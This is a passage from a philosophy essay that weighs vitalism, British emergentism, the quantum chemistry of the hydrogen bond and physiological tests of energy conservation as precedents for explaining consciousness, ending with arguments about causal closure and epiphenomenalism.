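Chalmers also makes the historical claim that vitalists wanted to know how a merely physical system could reproduce, adapt and maintain itself, and never asked why these functions were accompanied by life. On this view, Dennett had to invent his vitalist because no real one asked that question. Chalmers expects every puzzle about external objects to be about functions in the same way, because we can observe only their structure and behaviour. He argues that we know of something more only in our own case.

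Chalmers's second reply, as *Hylomorphism and the Construct of Consciousness* reports it, is that vitalists introduced the vital spirit to explain the behaviour of living things. Once biologists could explain that behaviour without it, nobody had any reason to believe in it. Experience is different, he argues, because it is itself one of the things that need explaining. Dennett thinks this difference counts against Chalmers. Vitalists at least had independent phenomena for their vital principle to explain, he says, whereas someone who adds experience to the basic features of physics might as well add cuteness.

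*Hylomorphism and the Construct of Consciousness* challenges the second reply on different grounds. Hylomorphism is the view, derived from Aristotle, that structure is a basic feature of the world, and that living things and their activities consist of matter organised in particular ways. If seeing a tomato is such an activity, one can explain it fully, including how the tomato looks, by describing the powers of the perceiver and the tomato, the parts of each that are involved, and how these work together. Anyone who says that something is left over has therefore assumed that hylomorphism is false, so their idea of experience is as much a product of theory as the vital spirit was. This shows that the hard problem rests on assumptions about nature. But Chalmers could fairly ask how the coordination of a perceiver's parts explains the look of the tomato, and calling the look an aspect of the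 coordinated activity does not answer that question.

Garrett disputes Chalmers's comparison with vitalism. In *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness and the 'Hard Problem'* (2006), he argues that Dennett's analogy has merit and that the history calls for scepticism. His earlier *Vitalism and teleology in the natural philosophy of Nehemiah Grew* (2003) discusses an actual vitalist. Grew, an English naturalist who died in 1712, held that matter needs a vital principle to direct it towards its ends. He had religious reasons to resist the rival idea that matter is active by itself, because it would let nature run largely without God. He also described the body's many contrivances as only the "hull and tackle" of a creature that senses and thinks.

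*Vitalistic Approaches to Life in Early Modern England* compares Grew, Henry More and Ralph Cudworth, who attributed life to an immaterial spirit, with Francis Glisson, Margaret Cavendish and Anne Conway, who attributed it to matter itself. All six held that life is irreducible and extends beyond plants and animals into what we now call inorganic nature. Someone who believes inorganic matter is alive can hardly use "life" to mean the ability to reproduce or repair damage. So Chalmers's claim that no vitalist ever saw a hard problem of life is probably too strong.

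But he made one exception, for consciousness itself, and much of this evidence may fall under it. Directing matter towards an end is a function, and Grew adds a creature's sensing and thinking to the hull and tackle. If those who found life in all matter meant that matter has some faint form of perception, they too were thinking about experience. In that case Garrett has found people who faced something like the hard problem long before Chalmers named it, but science did not go on to solve their problem. For the analogy to support optimism, Garrett would need vitalists who believed in something distinct from both function and experience, and who gave up that belief because biologists explained the functions.

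If people stopped asking what consciousness is, it would still matter why. McGill University's *When the History of Science Sheds Light on the Philosophy of Mind* suggests that "What is consciousness?" may fade as "What is life?" has, once researchers have separated the components and explained each one, though it adds that no one can be certain of this. The question about life could fade without loss because nobody could point to anything the biologists' explanations had missed. A person in pain does seem able to point to something that such explanations would miss. If illusionists are right, that person is mistaken, but showing this requires an argument for illusionism, which the comparison with vitalism doesn't provide.

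### Baetu's three tests

Whatever vitalists believed, Chalmers still needs a way to distinguish experience from what biologists have explained. A good test would pick out experience without also picking out much of ordinary biology. *The Problem of Hard and Easy Problems* (Baetu, 2023) examines three tests that Chalmers has offered, with sunburn as the main counterexample.

One test is whether we can define something by its function. According to Chalmers, mechanisms explain functions, and experience is not a function. Baetu first asks whether anyone has established that second claim. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the brain's visual areas, say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when pressed they often guess correctly what is there. This suggests that vision can function without experience. But the same people bump into objects on their blind side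 and do not act on what they can guess unless an experimenter prompts them, which suggests that experience does have some function. Neither conclusion is safe, because the damage is to the brain, and the experience and the performance might each depend on the brain separately. No one has managed to change experience alone and see what follows.

Baetu's next example is sunburn. Ultraviolet light inflames the skin, which increases blood flow and turns the skin red. The redness very likely does nothing for the body, so it has no function, but the blood flow explains it completely. This refutes the test as Chalmers words it, because something without a function can still have a mechanical explanation. Chalmers has a natural way to repair the test, since he often says that physical accounts explain structure *and* function. Sunburn is not a counterexample to that broader claim, because the way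 skin full of blood reflects light is a matter of physical structure.

Chalmers's second test is whether a problem stays open after scientists have explained the brain's functions, and the hard problem seems to. Baetu replies that biology has many such questions. In the 1960s, researchers could explain how cells regulate genes and make proteins, and could still ask why sunburn accompanied these activities. Later work on inflammation showed that the activities help to cause sunburn. Even with Chalmers's own example, the gene, someone who accepts that biologists have explained how DNA carries hereditary information can sensibly ask how it also helps to hold a chromosome together.

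Researchers answered the sunburn question by learning more about the skin. Chalmers believes that the question about experience would remain unanswered even if they knew everything about the brain, and no example from dermatology can refute this. But Baetu does establish that the lack of an answer today is weak evidence that a question will never be answered. To show that the question about experience is different, Chalmers has to rely on his argument from what people can conceive.

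The third test concerns data. Chalmers says that first-person data, what subjects learn about their experience by having it, are not about objective functions, so explaining functions cannot explain them. Baetu compares two clinical measurements. Patients rate their pain from 0 to 10 by attending to how it feels, and clinicians rate inflamed skin on a four-point scale by looking at it. Both rely on how things seem to them. They have to compare ratings to discover that observers usually agree about the redness and that instrument readings match their ratings, whereas pain ratings often match nothing that others can measure. Baetu concludes that nobody can tell from an experience alone whether it also carries information about something a mechanism could explain.

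That is a fair point about what experiences can tell us, but it does not remove the difficulty. Baetu acknowledges in a note that explaining sunburn does not explain how a clinician assesses it through the experience of seeing the skin. Blood flow explains the state of the patient's skin, but the way red looks to the clinician remains to be explained. Baetu argues that Chalmers has given no reliable way of knowing in advance that mechanisms will not explain experience, without claiming to have shown that they will.

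A closer precedent would be a case where people held that no amount of knowledge about the parts could reveal how the whole behaves, and researchers then worked it out from the parts. LaPorte suggests looking for one in the history of emergentism but has not found one there. Some emergentists did claim that the behavior of chemical compounds could not be worked out from knowledge of their parts.

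## Chemical bonds and the deduction of higher-level facts

C. D. Broad gave the most careful version of that claim in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He belonged to a line of British philosophers, beginning with John Stuart Mill in 1843, who thought that everything consists of matter and rejected both souls and Driesch's entelechy. But they held that when particles are arranged in certain ways, the whole gains powers that nobody could work out from the parts. Philosophers now call this tradition British emergentism, and its members took their favourite examples from chemistry.

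### Clocks, taps and silver chloride

Broad observed that someone who has never seen a clock can predict exactly how it will behave, given a description of its springs and wheels and a knowledge of the laws of mechanics learned from other things. Silver chloride seemed different. A chemist in 1925 could learn its properties only by studying a sample, not by studying silver and chlorine separately or in their other compounds. Broad accepted that silver and chlorine completely determine what silver chloride is like, since the same elements combined in the same way always give the same substance. But as far as anyone knew, the law connecting the elements to the compound's properties was not a special case of a more general law. He called a property of a whole emergent if it could not be deduced, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes.

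Predicting the clock also takes more than facts about its parts. Even if we know how much water each of two taps delivers per minute, it does not follow logically that together they deliver the sum, because they may share a pipe. We need a law of composition, which states how the separate behaviours combine, and people learn such laws from experience. Some early critics objected that the laws of mechanics are therefore no easier to know in advance than the laws of chemistry. Broad had already granted this. He contrasted a single law of composition that covers every mechanical system, including those nobody has built yet, with a separate law for each compound.

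Broad was also tentative about chemistry, where he admitted he had no conclusive example of emergence. He thought it very probable that atoms consist of charged particles. If those particles all obeyed the same laws and combined according to one rule, a good enough mathematician could deduce which elements combine and how the compounds behave. Broad did not think this was impossible, but in 1925 he had little reason to expect it. In 1909, the chemist Walther Nernst had reviewed forty years of research and found no account of the chemical bond that went beyond what people could see for themselves. He suspected that a special force, somewhat like gravity, was involved.

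### The hydrogen molecule

Erwin Schrödinger published the basic equation of quantum mechanics in 1926. To use it, a physicist writes an expression for the total energy of a system, called the Hamiltonian. For atoms, this contains the masses of the particles and the electrical attractions and repulsions between them. The solutions give the states the system can be in and the energy of each. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied the equation to the simplest neutral molecule, which is made of two hydrogen atoms with one proton and one electron each. They estimated the energy with the protons held at various fixed distances from each other. If the energy at some distance is lower than that of two separate atoms, the atoms will bond.

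Let *a* and *b* be the known wave functions of an electron in the first atom and in the second. The obvious guess for the pair is a(1)b(2), with electron 1 in the first atom and electron 2 in the second. That guess yields a bond of only about 0.25 electronvolts, roughly a twentieth of the true strength. But electrons are identical, so a(2)b(1) is just as good a description, and Heitler and London combined the two:

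ψ± = a(1)b(2) ± a(2)b(1)

E± = 2E₀ + (J ± K) / (1 ± S²)

Here E₀ is the energy of a lone hydrogen atom, J is the electrical energy between the atoms when each electron stays with its own atom, and S measures how far the two wave functions overlap. K is the contribution from exchanging the electrons. It is negative at the distances where the bond forms, so the state with the plus sign has the lower energy and holds the atoms together. In the state with the minus sign, the atoms repel each other. Pauli's exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from sharing the same state, allows the bonding state only if the electrons have opposite spins. The principle also explains why a third hydrogen atom does not join the pair.

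The method gives a binding energy of about 3.1 electronvolts, using an integral that Yoshikatsu Sugiura worked out the same year. The measured value is about 4.75. The method also puts the nuclei 0.87 ångströms apart, while the true distance is 0.74. A guessed wave function can only underestimate the binding, and this one was crude because it left each atom's wave function unchanged as the other atom approached. In 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge used a more flexible function that allowed for the electrons' tendency to stay apart, and got 4.72 electronvolts.

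Physicists could set up this calculation without studying hydrogen molecules. They had come to trust the equation by applying it to single atoms, and Werner Heisenberg had already used the exchange of electrons to explain the spectrum of helium. The bond therefore followed from laws that physicists had learned from simpler wholes, as Broad said it would if chemistry were like clockwork. In 1927 a believer in special chemical forces could still have pointed to the third of the binding energy that the calculation missed. After 1933, at least in hydrogen, almost none of the binding energy was left for such a force to explain.

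### What ended emergentism

Brian McLaughlin (1992), in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism*, argues that results like this one destroyed the movement. On McLaughlin's reading, Broad was committed to "configurational forces", basic forces that only certain arrangements of particles exert. Schrödinger's equation does not exclude them, because it does not specify which energies belong in the Hamiltonian. But chemists can explain bonding without them, using electrical forces alone, and molecular biologists later explained much of heredity on the same basis. McLaughlin finds "not a scintilla of evidence" for forces peculiar to chemicals or living things. He concludes that emergentism was a coherent hypothesis and that scientists, not philosophers, discredited it. Broad's book was the movement's last major work, and quantum mechanics was developed almost immediately afterwards.

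McLaughlin also gives Broad some credit. A mechanist of 1925 would have tried to explain bonding by adding up the properties of individual electrons, and Broad was right that this could not work. The exchange term K, for instance, has no counterpart in either atom alone.

Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute this history in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They searched the literature of the period and found no one who treated quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism. Philosophers did attack emergentism throughout the 1920s and 1930s. Stephen Pepper argued in 1926 that it was unstable, because it collapses into ordinary materialism if emergent properties depend on the parts and becomes dualism if they are independent. The British emergentist Samuel Alexander had said that people must accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", as facts that can't be explained,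 which offended the logical empiricists, who wanted a unified science. Many physicists were friendlier. Niels Bohr wrote in 1933 that biologists must take the existence of life as a starting point that they cannot explain, much as physicists take the quantum of action.

They make a good case about why philosophers lost interest in the doctrine, but they do not try to show that Broad's chemical forces exist or dispute McLaughlin's claim that the doctrine is false. The reason philosophers lost interest in a theory need not be the reason it is wrong. The induction from past success requires only that physicists deduced something Broad thought might never be deduced.

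### How complete is the reduction?

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws needed for "the whole of chemistry" were now known, and that only the difficulty of solving the equations remained. That difficulty was severe, and Hendry's *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation* contrasts two responses to it. John Clarke Slater wanted models of bonding that stayed close to the fundamental principles, while Charles Coulson cared more for models that explained a wide range of chemistry and stayed connected to the explanations chemists already used.

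The difficulty of solving the equations does not count against the reduction in Broad's sense, because he asked what could be deduced in theory. He imagined replacing the physicist Ernest Rutherford with a "mathematical archangel" who could do any calculation and see atoms as easily as we see haystacks. Some philosophers of chemistry doubt that even the archangel could complete the deduction, mainly because of the shape of molecules.

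Ethanol and dimethyl ether each contain two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen, but the atoms are joined differently. At room temperature ethanol is a liquid and dimethyl ether is a gas. Since they contain the same nuclei and electrons, they have the same full Hamiltonian, which includes every particle and interaction. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, describes this as a long-standing problem, because it means that nobody can strictly derive a molecule's structure from quantum mechanics. In practice chemists hold the nuclei still, as Heitler and London did, and calculate what the electrons do around them. Hendry therefore distinguishes the full Hamiltonian from the one into which a chemist has already put a structure. He concludes that structure is strongly emergent and exerts downward causation, in which a whole influences its own parts.

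Seifert, in *The Strong Emergence of Molecular Structure*, replies that this is coherent only if the structure at one moment affects the parts at a later moment, and that even then Hendry has left three challenges unanswered. One weak step is the inference that if a molecule's quantum state now does not fully determine its quantum state a moment later, the chemical structure must determine the rest. Seifert points out that this does not follow.

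The existence of two isomers is also weaker evidence against deducing chemical structure from physics than it seems. One law can permit many states, as the law of gravity permits many orbits. A chemist who calculates the energy of different arrangements of these nine nuclei finds one low point at ethanol and another at the ether, and which one a sample contains depends on how it was made. It is harder to explain why the nuclei have fairly definite positions at all, since the exact lowest-energy state of an isolated molecule does not single out one arrangement. This looks like part of the general puzzle of how quantum systems come to have definite properties, which arises for tables as much as for molecules.

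So Dirac overstated what physicists could derive. But the remaining gap is not the one Broad described, because chemists now routinely calculate the properties of compounds nobody has made, and they don't need a separate law for each one.

### The smell of ammonia

Broad used a textbook example to ask what the archangel could deduce if chemistry were mechanistic. Nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through a mixture of them. The compound, ammonia, has three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, dissolves readily in water and has a pungent smell. The archangel could deduce all of this except the smell. He could predict what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and to the olfactory nerves. But he could not know that a smell would accompany these changes, let alone that it would be the smell of ammonia, unless someone told him or he had smelled it himself.

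Quantum chemists have since made the deductions that Broad assigned to his archangel. They can calculate the shape of the ammonia molecule and its reactions, but none of these calculations describes how ammonia smells. In his notes, McLaughlin sets aside what the emergentists said about conscious experience and defends his verdict only for chemistry and biology. Quantum mechanics therefore did not refute Broad's claim about smell, although it refuted the rest of his case.

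Broad also argued that we can describe a movement nobody has ever seen by giving its direction and speed, but we cannot form the concept of sky-blue in this way, however long we reflect on colour in general or on other shades we have seen. Someone therefore has to see sky-blue before anyone can discover which vibrations go with it, and the same holds for smells. Broad conceded that it is always possible that a bodily process such as breathing looks emergent only because we are ignorant of its structure or poor at mathematics. He denied that this could be true of colours and smells.

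Broad drew this line between chemical behaviour and smells before quantum chemistry existed, so it was not a response to losing the argument about silver chloride. The distinction also limits how much the chemical case supports optimism about explaining the mind. Physicists refuted his claim about chemical compounds, which he held provisionally for want of a better theory, but they did not refute his claim about smells, which he thought he could prove.

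Broad's argument may not prove his conclusion. The archangel lacks a concept that people acquire by smelling things, and Broad inferred that the archangel is ignorant of a further fact about the world. Frank Jackson's later argument about Mary, who knows all the physics of colour before seeing any, relies on much the same inference. But a person can know a fact under one description and fail to recognise it under another, as people knew about water long before they knew it was H₂O. If the smell is itself a process in the brain, the archangel may already know about it without knowing that it is a smell.

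### Deducing that water is H₂O

The philosophers David Chalmers and Frank Jackson argue in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001) that physicists have reductively explained something only if a person who knew all the underlying facts, and reasoned well enough, could work out the higher-level facts without further observation.

For water, one can start from a complete description of the particles and calculate where there are large bodies of H₂O and how they move, freeze and boil. This step changes only the scale, because both descriptions are in the language of physics. One also needs to know how these bodies look and feel to people. Anyone who has the concept of water can then recognise them as the clear liquid that fills the lakes and falls as rain, and conclude that water is H₂O.

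Chalmers and Jackson do not think this deduction requires a definition of water. They compare the concept of water to the concept of knowledge. Suppose Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's conclusion is true. Most readers can tell that Smith does not *know* it, although philosophers have tried for decades to define knowledge without success. Having a concept enables people to apply it to a case once they have enough information about the case.

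The starting information has to include more than physics. Physics alone does not exclude additional, nonphysical things, so Chalmers and Jackson add the statement that the world contains nothing beyond what the description requires. They add a "you are here" marker because the universe might contain another planet where a different substance, XYZ, fills the lakes, and a complete description of the universe would not show which planet is ours. They also add all the facts about experience, because if these do not follow from physics, nobody could deduce from physics how water looks. This last addition keeps their account of water neutral about the mind, but it also means they have not shown that physics alone entails every ordinary fact about water.

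Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, to whom Chalmers and Jackson were replying, had argued in 1999 that no such deduction exists even for water or heat. Their example is a "ghost heat" that is not physical but has the same effects as the motion of molecules. They argue that nothing in microphysics excludes ghost heat, and that we reject it because the simpler theory is better. Chalmers and Jackson answer that ghost heat is excluded by their statement that there is nothing more. This is a fair reply, since they never said that the statement belonged to physics.

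Block and Stalnaker's other objection is more troublesome. When we decide by reflection alone what would count as water, we may be drawing on everything our scientific culture has taught us, including a preference for simple theories. Chalmers and Jackson reply that experience can give us a concept without justifying our use of it. If the archangel needs to know that the world is simple, he can also learn that from the complete description. This works for beliefs about the world, but less clearly for the rules that take someone from a description of particles to a conclusion about water. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* argues that Chalmers and Jackson need such bridging principles and cannot account for them without making their thesis trivial.

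### Accepting an identity

Block and Stalnaker give a different account of what chemists achieved. Chemists found that water and H₂O occur in the same places and behave in the same way. Supposing that they are one thing was simpler than positing a law that connects two, and it explains more. If water is H₂O, facts about molecules explain why water boils and freezes as it does. On this view, chemists accept the identity without having to deduce it, because it is part of the best explanation of what they observe.

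An identity also doesn't need to be explained. Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can ask for evidence, but it makes no sense to ask why Twain was always where Clemens was. McLaughlin reports that the philosopher Robert Causey made this point about scientific theories in the 1970s. A reduction leaves something unexplained if it relies on an unexplained law linking the two levels, but not if it relies on an identity, though scientists must still justify the identity. McLaughlin thinks Broad would have agreed. Broad treated water and H₂O as one substance, and he would have allowed such identities in the archangel's deductions, but he would have counted an unexplained linking law as emergent.

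This makes the difference between a law and an identity crucial for pain. Suppose neuroscientists find that people are in pain exactly when their C-fibres fire. On Chalmers and Jackson's account, this finding would not reductively explain pain unless someone could deduce from the physical facts that a person is in pain. If nobody could, even in principle, physicalism would be false, and the link between C-fibre firing and pain would be a basic law much like Broad's law for the smell of ammonia. Chalmers and Jackson leave open in their paper whether the deduction is possible. A physicalist who accepts their standard has to show that it is, for example by arguing that being in pain just consists in being in a state that does what pain does.

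Block and Stalnaker's account requires less. Pain makes people pull their feet away from nails, and so does the firing of C-fibres. If pain and the firing of C-fibres are the same event, neuroscientists need only one cause and no extra law. They could then accept that pain is the firing of C-fibres, and "Why does it hurt when C-fibres fire?" would be no more answerable than "Why is water H₂O?" The archangel's failure to predict the smell of ammonia would show only that he had not acquired a certain concept.

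The evidence that pain is C-fibre firing would be weaker than the evidence that water is H2O. Observing humans cannot settle whether Levine's imagined aliens, who have no C-fibres, feel pain. A dualist who believes that a basic law links C-fibre firing to pain makes the same predictions about humans as an identity theorist, so the choice between them rests on simplicity. The identity would also leave Levine's explanatory gap open, though the identity theorist can attribute the gap to our having two very different ways of thinking about the same event.

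## Energy in living bodies and the case against a separate mental force

There is another reason besides simplicity for identifying pain with something in the brain. Pain makes people move, and many physicalists argue that it could not do so unless it were physical. They rely on causal closure, the claim that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, so far as it has a cause at all. David Papineau's *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* (2005) traces how scientists came to accept this claim, which they had no good reason to believe for much of the history of physics.

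### From Descartes to Helmholtz

Descartes held that the total motion in the world never changes, and he measured motion by mass and speed, ignoring direction. A mind could therefore steer particles in the brain without adding motion. Leibniz objected that the conserved quantity is momentum, which has a direction, so steering a particle changes it. He also thought that bodies change their motion only by colliding, which left the mind no way to act on them. Leibniz concluded that the mind never affects the body, not that the mind is physical. He thought God had arranged for the two to keep in step.

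Newton's physics again left room for a separate mental force. Newton allowed forces such as gravity to act without contact and set no limit on how many kinds of force there might be. His followers added magnetic, chemical, vital and mental forces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newton's original principles did not rule out a mental force that arises spontaneously, as people often suppose their decisions do.

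In 1847 the German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz published a pamphlet arguing that nature conserves energy. A stone thrown upwards loses energy of motion as it slows but gains an equal amount of potential energy, which turns back into energy of motion as it falls. Helmholtz opposed the idea of vital forces. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* recounts a legend that, as a student, he signed an oath in blood that only ordinary physical and chemical forces act in the organism. He argued that a vital force would make perpetual motion possible. If the force could briefly switch off a weight's gravity, the body could lift the weight without doing work, then get work from its fall, and repeat this indefinitely.

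Papineau points out that the law of conservation of energy excludes only some special forces. A mental force could obey the law if it stored the energy it took and later returned it, as a spring does. The phrase "nervous energy" survives from the time when many people believed in such a store. The law did exclude mental forces that arise spontaneously, because nothing would guarantee that they returned the energy they took. Physiologists had to examine living bodies to find out whether mental forces that conserve energy exist.

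### Rubner's dogs and Atwater's volunteers

One test is to compare the heat an animal gives off with the energy released by the food it burns. Graham Lusk's textbook *The Elements of the Science of Nutrition* describes early experiments in which the calculated heat came to only 74 to 90 per cent of the heat observed. The discrepancy came from a faulty method, but the experimenters concluded that the body must have other sources of heat.

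Max Rubner, a German physiologist, improved on this by obtaining two independent figures for a dog's heat output on the same day. He kept the dog in a chamber that measured the heat it gave off, while an attached apparatus measured the gases it breathed. He calculated how much protein the dog had burned from the nitrogen in its urine and faeces, and how much fat from the carbon it breathed out, after subtracting the protein's share. He counted 12.3 Calories of heat (the Calories on food labels) for each gram of carbon from fat, and about 25 or 26 for each gram of nitrogen. These values allowed for the energy that leaves the body unused, which for dried meat is about a quarter of the total.

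Lusk tabulates results for 45 days. On average, the measured heat was 1.42 per cent below the calculated heat when the animal fasted and 0.43 per cent above when it ate only meat. The totals for all 45 days differ by about 0.3 per cent, although those for one two-day fast differ by 3 per cent. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science credits Rubner with finally proving what Helmholtz and his circle had been proclaiming since the 1840s, that energy conservation applies to living organisms "or, at least, to dogs".

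In the United States, the chemist Wilbur Atwater and the physicist Edward Rosa built a chamber large enough for a man to live in for days. Water running through pipes carried off his heat, and the experimenters kept the space around the chamber at the temperature of its inner wall so that almost no heat leaked out. The apparatus was so sensitive that an observer outside could tell when the man turned over in bed. Atwater and Rosa tested it by burning alcohol inside and recovered, on average, 99.9 per cent of the expected heat, as they report in *A New Respiration Calorimeter and Experiments on the Conservation of Energy in the Human Body*.

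In January 1898 a man spent four days in the chamber, mostly reading and sleeping. Atwater and Rosa calculated that he should give off 2,275 Calories a day, and they measured 2,310, or 1.5 per cent more. In a less accurate experiment the year before, a man had pedalled a stationary bicycle connected to a dynamo for nearly eight hours a day, and the measured energy was 2.7 per cent less than the calculated figure. Errors in opposite directions look more like imprecision than like an unknown source of energy. Atwater and Rosa believed they were reasonably near to demonstrating conservation of energy in the human body, though they thought it might be unwarranted to say they had done so completely. Atwater continued the work with the chemist Francis Benedict, and Katch, in *Francis Gano Benedict*, puts their total at more than 500 experiments over 12 years.

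These experiments were strong evidence against a large source of energy unique to life. They could not rule out a small one, since 35 Calories a day is about 1.7 watts, nearly a tenth of the power that a human brain uses. A mental force that only triggered a few nerve cells would need far less than that. A calorimeter also could not detect a force that returned all the energy it took.

### The nerve impulse

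Physiologists looking for a smaller influence had to study the nerves themselves. In 1850 Helmholtz timed the impulse in a frog's nerve at roughly 30 metres per second, although his teacher had doubted that anyone could measure it. A century later the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how the impulse travels, using a squid nerve fibre thick enough to hold an electrode.

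A resting nerve fibre has more sodium outside its membrane and more potassium inside, and its interior is slightly negative. If the voltage rises far enough, the membrane lets sodium ions rush in, which raises the voltage further. The sodium flow then shuts off, and potassium ions flow out and restore the original voltage. Meanwhile the disturbance has set off the same changes in the next stretch of the fibre. Hodgkin and Huxley held the membrane at a series of fixed voltages, measured the current at each, and in 1952 summed up the process in an equation:

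C dV/dt = I − g_Na(V − E_Na) − g_K(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current arriving from neighbouring stretches. The other three terms are the currents carried by sodium, potassium and a small leak. In each, g measures how easily the ions pass, and E is the voltage at which their flow would stop. For sodium and potassium, g changes with voltage and time.

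Hodgkin and Huxley calculated from their equations that the impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and they measured 21.2. They had fitted the values of g to their measurements instead of deriving them from basic physics. But they had not used the speed of the impulse in the fitting, and their calculation from electrical quantities alone came within about 11 per cent of the measured speed.

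Papineau thinks that physiology and molecular biology did more than physics to persuade scientists of closure. Researchers learned a great deal about what happens inside cells and found nothing that required special forces. By the middle of the twentieth century few scientists still believed in mental forces, and in the 1950s philosophers began to publish the modern arguments for physicalism. *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, a commentary on an earlier paper of his, calls this history quick and sometimes openly speculative. The dates are consistent with his account, but they do not prove that the physiological findings changed philosophers' minds.

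### A hand in a flame

The causal argument for physicalism has three premises:

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, so far as it has a cause at all.
2. Mental events have physical effects.
3. These effects do not regularly have two separate causes, each sufficient without the other.

It follows that mental events are physical.

Suppose someone holds a hand over a candle for a bet and pulls it away when the pain becomes too much. (In a sudden burn, by contrast, the spinal cord can start to withdraw the hand before the person feels anything.) The hand moves because muscles in the arm contract. They contract because of electrical and chemical activity in the nerves, which results from earlier activity in the brain. If closure is true, some brain state was enough to make the hand move. But the pain made it move too. Unless the movement had two separate causes, the pain was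 not separate from the brain state.

Physicalists can also use the argument if they hold only that the brain state fully determines the pain, not that the two are identical. The brain state and the pain are still not separate causes on this view, and it explains why they always occur together.

The phrase "so far as it has a cause at all" allows for quantum mechanics, in which some events happen by chance. A nonphysical mind still could not influence these events unless closure were false, because physical conditions fix their probabilities and the mind would have to change those probabilities.

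"Physical" also needs a definition. If it means whatever physicists now recognise, closure is probably false, because they will revise their list. If it means whatever they will eventually recognise, nobody yet knows what closure means. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, answer that for this argument "physical" can mean "not irreducibly mental". Closure is then the claim that nothing outside the mind ever needs an irreducibly mental cause, and the physiological evidence supports this claim.

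### Does energy conservation prove closure?

Some philosophers try to derive closure from the conservation of energy. Dennett, for example, asks where a nonphysical mind would get the energy to change anything in the brain. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, reply that physicists treat conservation as conditional. By a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918, a system conserves energy if and only if the laws governing it are the same at all times. If a woman's soul acts on her brain only when she decides to raise her arm, the laws governing her brain are not the same at all times, so physicists should not expect it to conserve energy at that moment. Anyone who insists that it does conserve energy then has already assumed that no soul acts on it.

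Cucu and Pitts conclude that a good objection to such souls would have to come from studying the brain. However, Pitts (2019), in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, finds one difficulty in physics. In the simplest model that fits Einstein's theory of gravity, a mental influence would have to be equally strong at every place and time, so a human mind's influence would have to be zero. The difficulty may be smaller in more complicated models.

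*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* uses an imaginary case to argue that no set of physical facts entails closure. A nonphysical substance is about to stop a billiard ball, but a second nonphysical substance blocks the first. The ball rolls into the pocket just as physicists would predict, and no energy appears or disappears. But without the second substance the ball would have stopped, so on many accounts of causation that substance is a cause of the ball's reaching the pocket. Nobody has any reason to believe in such substances, but the case shows that closure does not follow from conservation.

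The remaining support for closure is inductive. Montero and Papineau argue that if special mental causes existed, they would probably have turned up by now. They concede that physiologists cannot yet account for every bodily movement, and that a failed search is sometimes weak evidence of absence, as when someone who visits a cellar only by day sees no bats. They reply that no other kind of investigation has found such causes either.

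Researchers have not searched the brain thoroughly for a separate mental force. Nobody has accounted for every influence on even one cell in a person's brain during a decision. The physicist Don Page writes in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) that there is "virtually no direct evidence" on whether known physics fully describes conscious beings. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) goes further and gives significant credence to undiscovered laws connected with consciousness. Hodgkin and Huxley's success in modelling a squid nerve fibre cannot rule out a force that acts only in conscious brains, because a fibre removed from the squid presumably feels nothing.

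The indirect evidence is nevertheless strong. Human nerve cells also work by moving ions across membranes, and a special force would have to act on those ions in a conscious brain and nowhere else. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, whom Pitts quotes, points out that any change in the brain's energy might be too small to measure, but admits that believers in such a force must give a reason to expect so small an effect. So closure is probably true of the brain, but scientists infer this mainly from other systems.

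### Does the pain do anything?

A dualist can accept closure and deny that pain moves the hand. On this view, called epiphenomenalism, the brain state causes both the movement and the pain, and the pain causes nothing. In the nineteenth century the biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which the engine produces but which does not help to drive it. Papineau names Frank Jackson and David Chalmers as recent defenders. (Others keep closure through Russellian monism, which places experience, or something like it, in the basic nature of matter.)

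Epiphenomenalism is consistent, and no experiment on behaviour could refute it, but it is hard to believe. It implies that when the person with the burnt hand says "that hurt", the pain does not help produce the words, and the same brain state would have produced them without any pain. *In Defence of Interactionism* argues that if experiences have no effects, whether people's judgements about them are justified does not depend on the experiences themselves. An epiphenomenalist can answer that people know their pain by having it, not through its effects. Even so, it would be a strange coincidence that they describe it correctly.

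William James raised a further difficulty for epiphenomenalism in the nineteenth century. Burns hurt and food is pleasant, as one would expect if feelings guide behaviour and natural selection has shaped them. If feelings did nothing, selection could not favour creatures whose burns hurt over creatures whose burns felt delightful, as long as both pulled their hands away. An epiphenomenalist would have to treat the match between how things feel and how useful they are as a lucky feature of the laws connecting brains with experience.

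### Two causes for one movement

A dualist who accepts closure and still believes that pain moves the hand must reject the third premise. Events sometimes have two sufficient causes. Papineau's example is a man who is shot and struck by lightning at the same moment, when either would have killed him. But that is a rare accident, whereas the pain and the brain state would have to coincide every time anyone acted on a feeling. Papineau argues that only a mechanism could make them coincide so regularly, and he sees no plausible one.

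Chalmers's basic laws would explain why the two always occur together, however, since it would be a law of nature that a certain brain state produces pain. The main problem is that the pain would then be redundant. The brain state would be enough to move the hand even if the law failed and no pain occurred, so the dualist would have gained very little over epiphenomenalism.

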